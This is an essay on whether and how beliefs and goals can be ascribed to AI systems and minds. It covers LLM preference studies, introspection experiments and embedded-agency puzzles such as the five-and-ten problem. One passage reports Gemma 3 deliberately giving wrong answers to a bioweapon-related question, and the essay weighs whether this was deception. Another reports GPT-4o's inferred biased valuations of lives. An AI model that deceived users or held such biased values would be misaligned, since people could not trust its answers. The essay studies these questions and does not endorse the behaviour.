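Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict text, and developers then usually train them further to be helpful. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a post from 2024, presents the stance as the best available way to explain what these models do. Developers don't write the rules a model follows, and knowing about its layers or graphics cards hardly helps anyone get a good answer from it. Smith and colleagues agree that the stance is often useful. They describe a programmer who decides that Google's model Gemini is confused because it thinks he is using a different software tool. He names the right tool in his prompt and tries again.

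Commenters on the post expected the stance to predict less for language models than it does for people. One pointed out that "want" already means different things for a thermostat and a person. Nobody who says that a thermostat wants a warm room expects it to make long-term plans. We don't yet know what to expect of a language model that "wants" something, and until we do, the word is of little use for predicting what the model will do. Another commenter said that predictions from the stance fail when a model hallucinates, that is, makes things up.

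Smith and colleagues explain the difficulty with a triangle of beliefs, desires and actions. If we know two of them, we can often work out the third. We can be fairly sure of an animal's desires, since most of what it does serves feeding, fleeing, fighting or mating, so we can infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, we are unsure of both beliefs and desires, so many different combinations of the two could explain its actions. Smith and colleagues compare saying that the model wants to reduce its error in training to saying that an animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness, which animals don't think about.

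Smith and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about viruses. The user says the right answer will help him make a biological weapon and a wrong one will make his project fail, and he tells the model to reply with a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter, as it would if it wanted to deceive him. But it frequently added that its answer was a deliberate attempt to disrupt his plan, which a deceiver would have hidden. Smith and colleagues think it more likely that the model was inclined both to refuse and to obey the instruction about the letter, and gave a wrong answer as a compromise. They allow that it may have been trying to deceive him and failed to suppress the disclaimer.

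The two readings predict different behaviour if the user stops demanding a single-letter answer. A model that wanted to refuse would then refuse, while one that wanted to deceive him might write a longer, more convincing falsehood.

Testing such predictions is hard because changing the situation may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it usually maintained this under questioning, and they concluded that the prompt had changed its belief about what it was. When they instead gave it a character from a set of test scenarios, such as a Secret Service agent, and then told it to stop role-playing, it nearly always went back to being Gemini. If a model says something false after such a prompt, it may want to mislead, believe what it says, or think it is writing fiction. If the model only converses, an observer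 also can't check whether its actions match its words. Smith and colleagues suggest that models which take actions, such as writing and running software, may be easier to interpret.

In some of these systems, somebody has written the goal down, which removes part of the uncertainty. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses characters in a simulated town called Smallville. Each character runs on a language model and a program that stores its observations and plans as English sentences. One character's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character met every resident, invited them all, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that little except the party connects these conversations.

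Here the behavioural and structural definitions agree. The goal predicts what the character does, and it is also a sentence in a file that the program gives the model whenever it makes a plan. We could reasonably expect different behaviour if somebody replaced that sentence. But the designers supplied this goal, so it isn't evidence of what the underlying model prefers when nobody has given it one.

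### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues set out to measure the preferences that language models have without being assigned any. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models had to reply with "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

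They then looked for a utility function that would account for the choices. In their model, the utility of an outcome varies randomly around an average μ with a variance σ², and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has an average of 0, and both have a variance of ½, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. A model that preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* would not fit any such function well.

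Larger models fitted better, and in the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples formed a circle of this kind. The larger models also gave gambles utilities closer to the average utility of the possible results, as the standard theory of rational choice requires. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense.

Some of the values they found are disturbing. They fitted a curve of the form *a* ln *N* + *b* to the utility of *N* lives in each country, then worked out which numbers of lives had equal utility. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny any such preference if asked directly. The figure is inferred from many small hypothetical choices. Nobody observed the model making that trade, so the figure is the sort of extrapolation that Shah's objection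 concerns.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities predict answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This shows that the ranking doesn't depend entirely on the A-or-B format. But the models were still stating preferences, so the test differs only modestly from the original questions.

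Other experiments suggest that such choices also depend on how a question is presented. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), paraphrasing the prompt mostly made no difference, but reordering the multiple-choice options substantially changed the choices of all six models. Mazeika and colleagues guard against this by combining both orders, so their method would treat a model that always answers "A" as indifferent between the two outcomes, even though it has not compared them.

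A less specific ascription may hold where a precise one fails. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asked models which of two patients should receive a kidney. Swapping the patients' descriptions or changing the order of the cases altered some of the decisions, but made no clear difference to the priority the models gave to patient attributes such as age. An observer who had said only that a model favours younger patients could have kept that ascription, despite getting some individual cases wrong.

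Changing the model's role is a more serious problem for *Utility Engineering*. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's ranking of countries shifts with the context it is deployed in. An exchange rate between lives may therefore describe a model in one role but not another, so anyone who quotes it has to specify the role.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a more direct test of whether a model's preferences predict its behaviour. The experimenters worked out how each model ranked a set of outcomes, then gave the model a task with either a high-ranked or a low-ranked outcome as the consequence. Other language models judged the work without knowing which consequence was attached. If the ranking described what a model wanted to bring about, the model should have done better work for outcomes it ranked highly. The judges found no improvement. Direct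 instructions about effort changed the quality of the work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task, so the tasks left room for better or worse work and the judges could detect the difference.

A person may also prefer one charity to another without writing a better essay when the preferred charity would benefit. Perhaps he always does his best, or doubts that the essay will make any difference. A model's doubts about the promised consequence could have a similar effect. But on the evidence so far, the utilities predict a model's stated preferences much better than they predict how hard it will work to satisfy them.

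### Consistent errors and random ones

If a system pursues the wrong goal, its mistakes should have something in common. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) turns this into a measurement by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the truth, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the squared error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always says 7 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that says 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has a squared error of 9, but all of it comes from variance because the average answer is correct, so its error-incoherence is 1. A third model that alternates between 7 and 11 has a bias of 1 and a variance of 4. Its squared error is therefore 5, and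 its error-incoherence is 0.8.

A model with a wrong goal would fail mostly through bias, and one with no consistent goal would fail mostly through variance, like an industrial accident. Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023 that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently and that a single goal describes them less well. If that is true of AI, the intentional stance should become less reliable as models improve. Mazeika and colleagues infer the opposite from the utilities they estimated for models.

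Both measurements could still be right, because one concerns choices between outcomes and the other concerns mistakes. Low error-incoherence also doesn't prove that an agent has a goal. The blue-shooting robot fires at the hologram on every visit, so its mistakes are perfectly consistent, but they come from a fixed routine.

### Usefulness as evidence

In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), the philosopher Christian List accepts that the intentional stance can reveal agency but denies that it defines agency. Dennett sometimes treats anything the stance predicts well enough as an agent by definition, which List thinks makes agency depend too much on the observer. He compares a good explanation in terms of beliefs and goals to a driving licence, which is evidence that somebody can drive but is not the ability itself. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much,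 but gravity is not the same thing as that explanatory success.

Language models can give inconsistent answers to different prompts, and critics conclude from this that the models have no stable beliefs or goals. List replies that training may still produce such states as a by-product, because an accurate picture of the world helps with many tasks. Whether it has done so is largely an empirical question.

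He also offers a test under which a mental state causes an action if the agent would not have acted without that state and would have acted the same way with it in other similar circumstances. The goal of holding the Valentine's party probably passes, since the character would have had no reason to invite everybody if its description had not mentioned a party. The rankings in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* seem to fail the test as causes of good work, because the work was no better when a highly ranked outcome depended on it.

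If the usefulness of ascribing a goal is evidence that an agent has it, the mistake in CoinRun is easy to explain. While the coin stayed at the end of the level, "it wants the coin" explained the agent's success, which was a reason to believe that the agent had that goal. The reason was weak because "it wants to go right" explained the success equally well, and the agent's behaviour in the first levels with the coin elsewhere outweighed it. List regards the evidence for agency as stronger when we cannot explain a system's behaviour without the intentional stance. Nobody has shown that the CoinRun agent meets that condition, since "run right and jump over obstacles" accounts for most of what it did.

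## What a mind learns about its wants from its own source code

In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Alexander imagines giving the robot a side module with human-level intelligence but no access to the source code, so the module can learn about itself only by watching the robot's behaviour. After enough time among ordinary blue objects, the module might decide, as the outside observers did, that it is a blue-minimiser, and think of this as a holy quest.

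When somebody fits the colour-inverting lens, the module notices that its vision has changed and that it is now shooting yellow things. Alexander imagines it horrified and ashamed, wondering why it no longer has the will to destroy blue objects. It consults several advisers. One says that robots care only about status and pretend to care about blue to impress potential allies. Another says that it contains two agents, one against blue and one against yellow, who might agree to take alternate days. A third recommends techniques for staying focused on its goal. Alexander thinks each is partly right, but that they are all explaining a failure to pursue a goal the robot never had.

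Suppose the module can now read the program. It finds the instruction to fire when the blue value passes a threshold, but nothing about the amount of blue in the world. What should the module conclude that it wants?

### Three answers

Alexander's verdict on the robot suggests that the module should say it never wanted to destroy blue things. It made the same mistake about itself as the outside observers. It also had no reason to be ashamed. Shooting yellow things through the lens was not a failure of will, because the program was doing what it had always done.

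This is right about the laser, but the program describes only the routine, and it was the module that felt ashamed. If the module would destroy the projector given the chance, and is distressed that it can't, it can fairly be said to want less blue, even if it acquired this want by misreading its own behaviour. The code shows that the want does not move the laser, but the module could still have it.

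One commenter asked why the module should care about blue at all. They said that if somebody replaced their own motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, with the robot's program, they would conclude that they had lost control of it, not that they had started to care about blue. They didn't think it mattered that the robot had been built this way. They identified with their reasoning, so they located their preferences there. Another commenter imagined the module begging people in blue shirts to run before its body turned round and saw them.

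Alexander doubted that the module would see things so clearly. He said that when a neurosurgeon stimulates the motor cortex and the patient's arm moves, the patient often attributes the movement to an itch or an uncomfortable position. He added that some patients with a damaged motor cortex say they could move their arm but don't feel like it. He gave no references for these claims. Somebody replied that they don't think they chose to kick when a doctor taps their knee with a hammer. Unlike the surgeon's patient, though, a person whose knee is tapped can see what makes their leg move. Reading the code would show the module what makes the laser fire, so it would have less need to invent a reason.

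Alexander later questioned whether the reasoning part of a person is the self. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, he describes himself as making long-term plans and fighting his lower-level instincts, but says he doesn't know how true this is. The part of him that plans may not be the conscious "I", since the conscious "I" also feels the desire to binge on Doritos. If so, the module can't find out what it wants just by locating the part that reasons.

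Another commenter on the robot asked whether it has two programs that don't interact, one that shoots at blue and one that thinks. If it does, "What does the robot want?" is a bad question, because "the robot" is a name for a casing with two systems inside it. The shooting program never wanted less blue, and the thinking program can't control the laser. Both of the other answers are then partly true, but of different systems. The thinking program hasn't lost control of the laser, though, because it never had it.

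### Whether the module can do anything

A reader asked Alexander whether the module can control the robot or only watch it. He replied that the robot is a metaphor for people, whose thoughts and words he regards as by-products of the processes that determine behaviour. He compared thoughts to the messages a program prints, such as "50% complete", rather than to the code that does the work. In his example, an opaque process leads someone to choose a sandwich shop because they have heard that its food is low in calories. The process then produces a sentence giving that reason, which is useful if a friend asks.

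One commenter found this alien. They could observe their own choice of a sandwich shop, which consisted of images of shops and feelings that pulled them towards one or another, often without any words. Another believed that thoughts are part of the processes that determine behaviour, so Alexander was offering a false choice between thoughts controlling those processes and thoughts being a by-product of them.

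If the module can only watch, the robot has the same policy with it as without it. An observer who ascribes wants from behaviour could never detect the module, and its reading the code changes nothing outside it. It is then most natural to describe the robot and the module as two separate systems.

If the module has a loudspeaker, it says before reading the code that it will destroy the projector the next time it sees one. After reading it, the module says that it will fire at the hologram again. The laser does the same thing in both cases, but the robot's speech is also an output, and it depends on a document that the observers didn't count among the robot's inputs. If somebody gives the module a copy of the program that shows a higher threshold, it may stop warning people in pale blue shirts.

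If the module can also steer the robot or edit the program, the old description fails for the laser too. A module that has come to hate blue might add an instruction to shoot projectors. One that is appalled at having shot people might delete the line that fires the laser. Observers can't tell which it will do from the robot's record of destroying blue objects or from the code of the original routine. The robot still has a policy, and somebody could write a longer black-box description that includes the code as an input. But the observers have never seen how the robot responds to reading its code, so to predict that, they would do better to ask what the module believes and wants. The next section discusses a further problem that a module would face if it tried to work out its own next action from the code.

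The module doesn't have to treat its past behaviour as a guide to what it should want, either. One commenter argued that even if a robot with some utility function is a good model of what a person does on autopilot, this gives the person no reason to pursue the robot's goal once he decides he doesn't want to.

What a system says is not enough to show that it has made such a decision. Another commenter described a robot that asks people to consult a wiser and kinder version of itself about what it wants, and "then goes right back to zapping blue." A variant says it wants to make babies happy and rescue grandmothers from fires, but blows up if anybody asks it to clarify its last answer. Its speech is a fixed routine, like the firing of its laser.

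### Taking the stance towards oneself

According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, everybody is in something like the module's position. A person's sense of being an agent must come from some parts of the mind taking the intentional stance towards other parts. On this account, a part that summarises mental activity does the introspecting. The goals people are aware of come from one part of the brain, which uses signals about value from another part to model the whole as an agent. Even thoughts and desires that feel internal are external to the part that observes them.

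The article presents this as a way of clearing up a confusion and offers no experiments to support it. It also goes further than Dennett's argument that intelligent beings can't avoid treating themselves as having beliefs and wants. Someone could accept that argument and still think people know their own wants more directly than anyone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) acknowledges that we can learn about our own minds in the ways we learn about other people's, such as from patterns in past behaviour. But philosophers generally think each of us also has a way of learning about our own mind that nobody else can use.

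In *To what degree do we have goals*, Alexander describes a test that people can apply to their own wants without seeing any code. When he is on a diet and has a cookie in front of him, he feels an urge to eat it. But he would have no urge to press a red button that teleported a cookie from the shop into his stomach, and he would gladly press a green button that removed the urge. A boy who wants to be an astronaut would press a button that made him one and avoid a button that removed his ambition. Alexander calls the boy's ambition a preference and his own desire for the cookie a mere urge.

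The test depends on how well people can predict what they would do, and the same person might press the green button one day and refuse to the next. A commenter gave the example of wanting to read the website TV Tropes, which is a nuisance before a job interview but welcome afterwards, when one needs to unwind.

### Shoppers who misjudged their reasons

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices and judgements (*Telling More Than We Can Know*, 1977). When people explain why they did something, they rely on general theories about what causes what. Their explanations are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. When a doctor's hammer makes someone's knee jerk, the cause is both noticeable and plausible, which would explain why nobody invents a reason for the kick.

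Some of their evidence came from experiments in which people's behaviour changed but their reports did not. In one, experimenters gave people electric shocks during a learning task, then asked them to repeat it. Some were told that the research was very important, and others that the experimenter was merely curious. Those given the weaker justification learned better the second time and showed smaller physical reactions to the shocks, as if they had decided the shocks weren't so bad, but they did not report significantly less pain.

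In another experiment, people who feared snakes heard what they thought was their own heartbeat. It sped up when a slide warned of an electric shock but not when they saw pictures of snakes. They later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds without believing they were heartbeats, but they did not say they were less afraid.

Nisbett and Wilson also ran their own experiments, which Alexander summarises in *The limits of introspection*. Shoppers who compared articles of clothing in a row chose the rightmost four times as often as the leftmost, whichever article was there. They explained their choices by qualities such as the fabric, and almost all of them denied that position could have mattered. In another experiment, people who had memorised words such as "ocean" and "moon" became more likely to name Tide when asked for their favourite detergent. They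 said they liked the box or that their mother used it.

The experimenters asked outsiders to guess which lists of words would influence which answers. The guesses were unrelated to the real effects but closely matched what the subjects believed about themselves. This comparison matters most for the module because it shows that people who had the mind in question judged the influences on it no better than people who could only observe or imagine it.

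Critics have attacked both the data and the interpretation. One reader of Alexander's summary looked into a study in which people who took a pill that supposedly caused palpitations tolerated shocks four times as strong as other people did. Only three of the twelve who took the pill thought it had played a part. The reader asked whether the pill might have affected only those three, in which case all twelve were right about themselves. If the fourfold figure is an average, and the other nine tolerated no more than usual, those three must have tolerated thirteen times the usual shock, which seems unlikely. But readers can't check, because Nisbett and Wilson took the subjects' explanations from unpublished data.

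*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls their review selective and incomplete, and argues that cues about what the experimenters expected could explain their results. It also objects to treating the similarity between subjects' and outsiders' explanations as evidence. The similarity would show little if both groups had been right, because subjects who knew their reasons would agree with outsiders who guessed well. But in the word-list experiment, both groups were wrong in the same way.

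*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) reconsiders the clothing experiment and argues that sceptics have misidentified what introspection is supposed to tell us. A shopper in that experiment may know that she prefers the last pair of stockings without knowing that its position made her prefer it. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel similarly distinguishes not knowing why one chose a pair of socks from not knowing what one is currently experiencing, though he thinks people are often wrong about their current experience too.

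Given this distinction, the experiments don't undermine everything people believe about their own wants. The clothing experiment casts doubt on the shopper's account of what caused her preference, but not on her claim to have it. The snake experiment is more troubling, because the people in it may have been wrong about how afraid they were. But they may instead have been just as afraid as before and a little braver, and we can't tell which from how close they went to the snake.

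### The swapped photographs

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, wrote that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, yet no experimental programme was continuing its work. They had introduced a method to remedy this. The earlier experiments could usually show only that people had misjudged their reasons as a group, but Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, caught individuals giving reasons for choices they had not made.

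An experimenter showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, he handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead. Some participants had two seconds to choose, some had five, and some could take as long as they liked.

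The participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent. Including the swaps they said they had noticed when interviewed afterwards, they detected no more than 26 per cent. They missed swaps between very different faces as often as swaps between similar ones. They noticed only slightly more swaps when they had unlimited time.

Raters who didn't know which choices had been swapped found the participants' explanations for those choices as confident, detailed and emotional as their explanations for real ones. Some participants referred to features that only the rejected face had. For example, a man who had chosen a blonde woman said he liked her dark hair. Others must have been describing their original choice, as when they praised a smile though the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn.

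The participant who mentions dark hair is reasoning like an onlooker. He sees which face he apparently chose and works out what he must have wanted, just as someone might infer a want from the purchase of a bottle of wine. But the participant who remembers the smile has information an onlooker lacks, so people don't rely on this method alone. Johansson and colleagues say their experiment warrants no conclusions about the mechanism, and they don't doubt that people can form specific and detailed intentions. Choosing between two strangers' faces also matters very little, and people may pay more attention to choices they care about.

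*The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite mistake. People very confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if they had reached it through an incorrect action, and their preferences changed as a result. A false belief about what one chose can therefore affect what one later wants. If the module works the same way, its theory that it was on a quest against blue may have helped give it that quest.

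### Models that predict their own behaviour

A language model does not consult a readable program when it describes itself. *Looking Inward* (2024) tested whether such models can know about their own behaviour in another way, by training them to predict properties of what they would do in hypothetical situations. The models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data did. Their confidence was also well calibrated, meaning that it matched how often they were right. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed accordingly.

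This again compares an insider with outsiders, and here the insider did better. *Looking Inward* concludes that the models have privileged access to information about themselves. This fits the results, although the paper leaves more complex situations to future research.

Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, however, had to say what had caused a choice, while the models only had to predict their own behaviour. A model might do this by running part of the computation that would produce the behaviour, much as someone asked whether he would eat a raw onion imagines the taste and notices his disgust. He learns something about himself that a stranger might not know, but he doesn't learn why onions disgust him. Similarly, a model may predict its own choice correctly without being able to identify the goal, if any, that the choice serves.

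### The interpreter's own beliefs

If people discover their wants by ascribing them to themselves, one might conclude that wants are only a convenient way of speaking. Alexander comes close to this view in a comment on *The limits of introspection*, where he says he doesn't think there are true preferences. If he eats dinner at six every day, he can generalise that he prefers to eat at six, but he thinks it would be false to say that a stable preference causes him to do so.

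A commenter on *To what degree do we have goals* objected that if people only pretend to have goals because it is convenient, the same should be true of beliefs, since the intentional stance ascribes both together. But the commenter had been trying to find out the truth about the robot, and had treated themselves as having beliefs and goals in order to do so. If the theory left no room for that, they would look for another one. They added that if humans fail to meet some definition of "having goals", such as the one in formal utility theory, we can easily discard the definition.

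We can sharpen the objection by asking who does the ascribing. An observer who says that the robot wants less blue *believes* that it does, and says so because he *wants* to predict what it will do. If his belief exists only because a second observer finds it convenient to ascribe it to him, the second observer's belief requires a third observer, and so on. Either this never ends, or it ends with somebody who has beliefs whether or not anyone ascribes them, in which case having beliefs isn't just a matter of ascription.

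Dennett can reply that the regress never starts. In his view, the observer has a belief if the intentional stance *would* predict the observer's behaviour well. This can be true even when nobody takes the stance, just as sugar is soluble even if it never gets wet. The bars in Dennett's noisy pictures are also there whether or not anyone sees them. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes his view that there is sometimes no fact about exactly which beliefs and desires a person has, but that when and why this happens is an objective matter.

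This answers the charge that beliefs are merely convenient, but it leaves a smaller worry. Saying that the stance "would predict well" seems to assume a predictor with beliefs and purposes. Dennett's definition of a pattern partly removes this assumption, because once we fix a way of writing descriptions, whether one description is shorter than another is a fact about the data. But someone still has to decide how many errors to tolerate for a short description, and that depends on what they want it for.

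A similar regress could arise inside the head. If one part of the mind takes the intentional stance towards the rest, that part seems to need beliefs of its own, and perhaps a smaller part to ascribe those beliefs to it. Dennett would answer by explaining how parts that understand nothing could do the interpreting. A simple circuit in a mouse's brain might produce the signal for "wants cheese" whenever the mouse turned towards cheese, and we could explain the circuit without supposing that it believes anything.

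Even if intelligent beings can't avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves, that doesn't show they have beliefs or wants, since an illusion might be unavoidable too. But asserting that one has none is awkward. Suppose the module reads its code and announces through its loudspeaker that it has no beliefs or wants. It may be right that no want of its own moves the laser. But an observer would best predict the announcement by assuming that the module believes what it has read and wants people to know.

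## Making decisions while knowing one's own program

If the robot's module could steer the robot as well as read its code, it would have decisions to make. Suppose it cares only about money, and somebody offers it a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It has to work out how much money it would have after taking each one, so it has to treat both choices as possible. But it will take only one bill, and if its choice follows from its program, it may discover which one before it has finished choosing.

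In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the difficulty with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. To him the game is a function that turns button presses into pictures, so he can work out what each sequence of presses would produce and pick the best. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect. Her choice is itself a fact about that world, and she will make only one, so it isn't clear what it means for her to compare it with choices that never happen.

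The usual mathematics fails if Emmy already knows what she will do. An agent normally evaluates an action *A* by the probability of each result *B* given that it does *A*:

P(*B* | *A*) = P(*B* and *A*) / P(*A*)

If Emmy is certain that she won't take the ten, both probabilities on the right are zero for that action, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. A perfect reasoner can't avoid this by being less certain, because standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, and what a deterministic program does in a given situation follows logically from the program. A perfect reasoner that knew its program and its situation would therefore already know its choice.

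### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that starts out not knowing its choice can run into a worse problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent, *A*, that chooses between the bills by searching for proofs, and a universe, *U*, that pays out whichever bill the agent takes. Both are short programs, and each can refer to the other's code.

```
A():
    search for proofs of sentences of the form
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
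    if the search finds one with x > y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10

U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5
```

Each sentence the agent looks for gives each bill a value, *x* or *y*, which can be 0, 5 or 10. The next line makes the agent take the five if it has proved a sentence in which the five is worth more. The last line makes it take the ten otherwise. The universe's two lines pay 10 for taking the ten and 5 for taking the five. If the agent searches for long enough, it always proves a sentence in which the five is worth more and takes the five, although one would expect it to find no such proof, since the ten really is worth more.

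The trouble comes from the following sentence, *S*: "If the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0." Suppose the agent finds a proof of *S*. According to *S*, the five is worth more, so the agent takes the five. It gets 5, so the first half of *S* is true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the ten, and in logic an "if … then" sentence is false only when its condition is met and its consequence fails. Similarly, someone who promises to pay a million dollars if an ordinary die shows a seven can't break that promise.

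So if *S* has a proof, *S* is true. This doesn't yet show that *S* has a proof, and at this point Löb's theorem comes in. The logician Martin Löb published it in 1955. In plain words, if a system of proof can show that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. Writing □*S* for "*S* has a proof" and ⊢ for "the system proves", we get:

if ⊢ (□*S* → *S*), then ⊢ *S*

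The argument above uses only the two programs, so the agent's proof system can reproduce it. The system can therefore prove that if *S* is provable, then *S* is true. By Löb's theorem, it can prove *S*. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

By Löb's theorem, a proof system that could prove, for every statement, that a proof of the statement implies its truth could also prove every statement, including false ones. This is surprising because one might expect a proof system to accept that implication for every statement. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that the theorem makes standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent when they describe agents that reason about themselves, and proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

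*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) outlines why the theorem holds. The proof uses a sentence *L* that refers to itself: "If *L* has a proof, then *S* is true." Suppose *L* has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can prove that *L* has one. Combining this with *L* gives a proof of *S*, and we are assuming that a proof of *S* would make *S* true. So if *L* has a proof, *S* is true, which is what *L* states. We have therefore proved *L*, and *S* follows.

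Everything the agent proves is true. Its mistake is using this kind of "if" to find out what *would* happen. "If the agent takes the ten, it gets 0" is true only because the agent doesn't take the ten, and "if the agent takes the ten, it gets a million" is true for the same reason. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of *S* spurious. Thinking longer doesn't correct the error, because the agent finds the proof through a long search.

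Replacing the ten with a hundred-dollar bill wouldn't help either, because the argument for *S* never uses the value of the bill the agent leaves behind. A later section discusses inferring goals from how actions depend on consequences. An observer who used that method would think the agent didn't care how much that bill was worth, even though its programmer meant it to take the more valuable one.

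The example is slightly biased toward the five, because the agent takes the five when it finds a proof and the ten only by default. We could instead have it search proofs from shortest to longest and act on the first that gives a value for both bills. It would then take the ten, because a short proof shows that the five pays 5 and the ten pays 10. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they don't get much longer when the universe is harder to predict. If the universe calculates the same payoffs in a complicated way, the agent may find the spurious proof first.

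People have no trouble taking the ten. Someone who knows that she will take it can still ask what would happen if she took the five. If her reasoning also covers herself, she may conclude something absurd, such as that she would have to be blind. Her mistake is harmless because taking the five still looks worse, but the agent's absurd prediction does harm because it is about the ten, the better choice. Demski and Garrabrant don't expect deducing their own actions to cause intelligent machines much trouble. They use the example to show that we don't yet understand how anyone evaluates an action they know they won't take.

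### Repairs

Making the agent slightly unsure of its choice is not enough. Suppose a robot is confident that it will turn left, and believes that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. The probability of turning right is no longer zero, so the formula works. But the robot expects a damaged robot to malfunction in many other harmful ways, so it concludes that turning right is dangerous and keeps turning left even if the road on the right is better.

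The usual fix is to make the agent occasionally act at random. An agent that plays the five-and-ten game many times will then sometimes take the ten and learn that doing so yields 10. The agent must not be able to predict when it will act at random, or it may treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about the others.

Exploration costs the agent little in this game. If it explores in 2 per cent of rounds and picks either bill with equal probability, it will take the five in 1 per cent of rounds and lose an average of five cents a round. In other settings, exploration can do more harm. In a comment on *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), an online version of part of the same work, Garrabrant points out that an agent with no reset button will sometimes do something irreversible while exploring, such as shutting itself off.

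An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploration. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer, who can read its source code, wants a guard who would never steal. If the agent steals at random while exploring, the theft might be profitable, because the interviewer can't foresee it and may not think a single lapse worth punishing. The agent then learns that stealing is profitable. But if it adopts stealing as its normal policy, the interviewer will see this in the code and won't hire it. The agent learned the results of stealing unpredictably, which differ from the results of stealing whenever it is profitable.

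Garrabrant also mentions the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it will take one action takes a different one. If its proof system proves only truths, the agent can never prove what it is going to do, because following the rule would make the conclusion false. Garrabrant says that such an agent, given enough time, will prove that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 10. The rule is less reliable when the agent can find only some of the proofs. It might then fail to prove "I take the five" but prove "I take the five and 1 + 1 = 2", which is enough to restart the loop.

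### Levi and Rabinowicz on predicting one's own choice

The chicken rule stops an agent from being certain of its choice while it is still choosing. The philosopher Isaac Levi had already argued that a rational chooser must lack this certainty. His slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction, and he defended it again in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi, 2007). In its weak form, the thesis is that someone choosing between options must regard each as a serious possibility. In its strong form, which Wolfgang Spohn had defended in 1977, she should not assign probabilities to her options at all.

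Levi argues for the strong thesis by considering bets. Suppose a woman who prefers the ten to the five can buy a ticket that pays a dollar if she takes the ten. She would pay any price below a dollar, since she could then take the ten and profit from the ticket. If the price she would pay measures her probability, she must be certain that she will take the ten. By the weak thesis, the five is then no longer an option for her. The same argument rules out every inferior option in any choice, which leaves nothing for the principles of rational choice to exclude. Levi concludes that she should not assign probabilities to her own options.

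Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), replies that betting on an action is not the same as deciding to do it. If the woman has any doubt that she will take the ten after buying the ticket, she may refuse to pay 99 cents for it. He compares her to a driver behind a slow vehicle who is willing to swerve and accelerate together, but is not willing to accelerate if he isn't sure that he will swerve.

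Levi answered that this misdescribes her choice. She is choosing between combinations, such as buying the ticket and taking the ten, and someone who chooses a combination can't doubt that she will carry out both parts. If she considers the ticket on its own, she is treating her choice of bill as outside her control, so she is no longer deliberating about it.

Rabinowicz accepts that a bet on one's own action is a poor measure of its probability, because the offer of the bet gives one a new reason to act. He concludes that such probabilities exist but can differ from those implied by the bets one would accept. If a woman has ordered fish on each of her last twenty visits to a restaurant, she has good evidence that she will order it tonight, even after she opens the menu.

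Levi could allow her the probability, but he thinks it would be useless to her as she decides. Rabinowicz suggests two uses. She can spend less time on dishes that she is unlikely to order and that don't look attractive. Predictions can also explain why some decisions are unstable. In a well-known example, a man believes that Death is waiting for him in either Aleppo or Damascus, whichever Death has predicted he will visit. The more he leans towards Aleppo, the more likely it seems that Death is there, and the better Damascus looks. The reverse happens when he leans towards Damascus.

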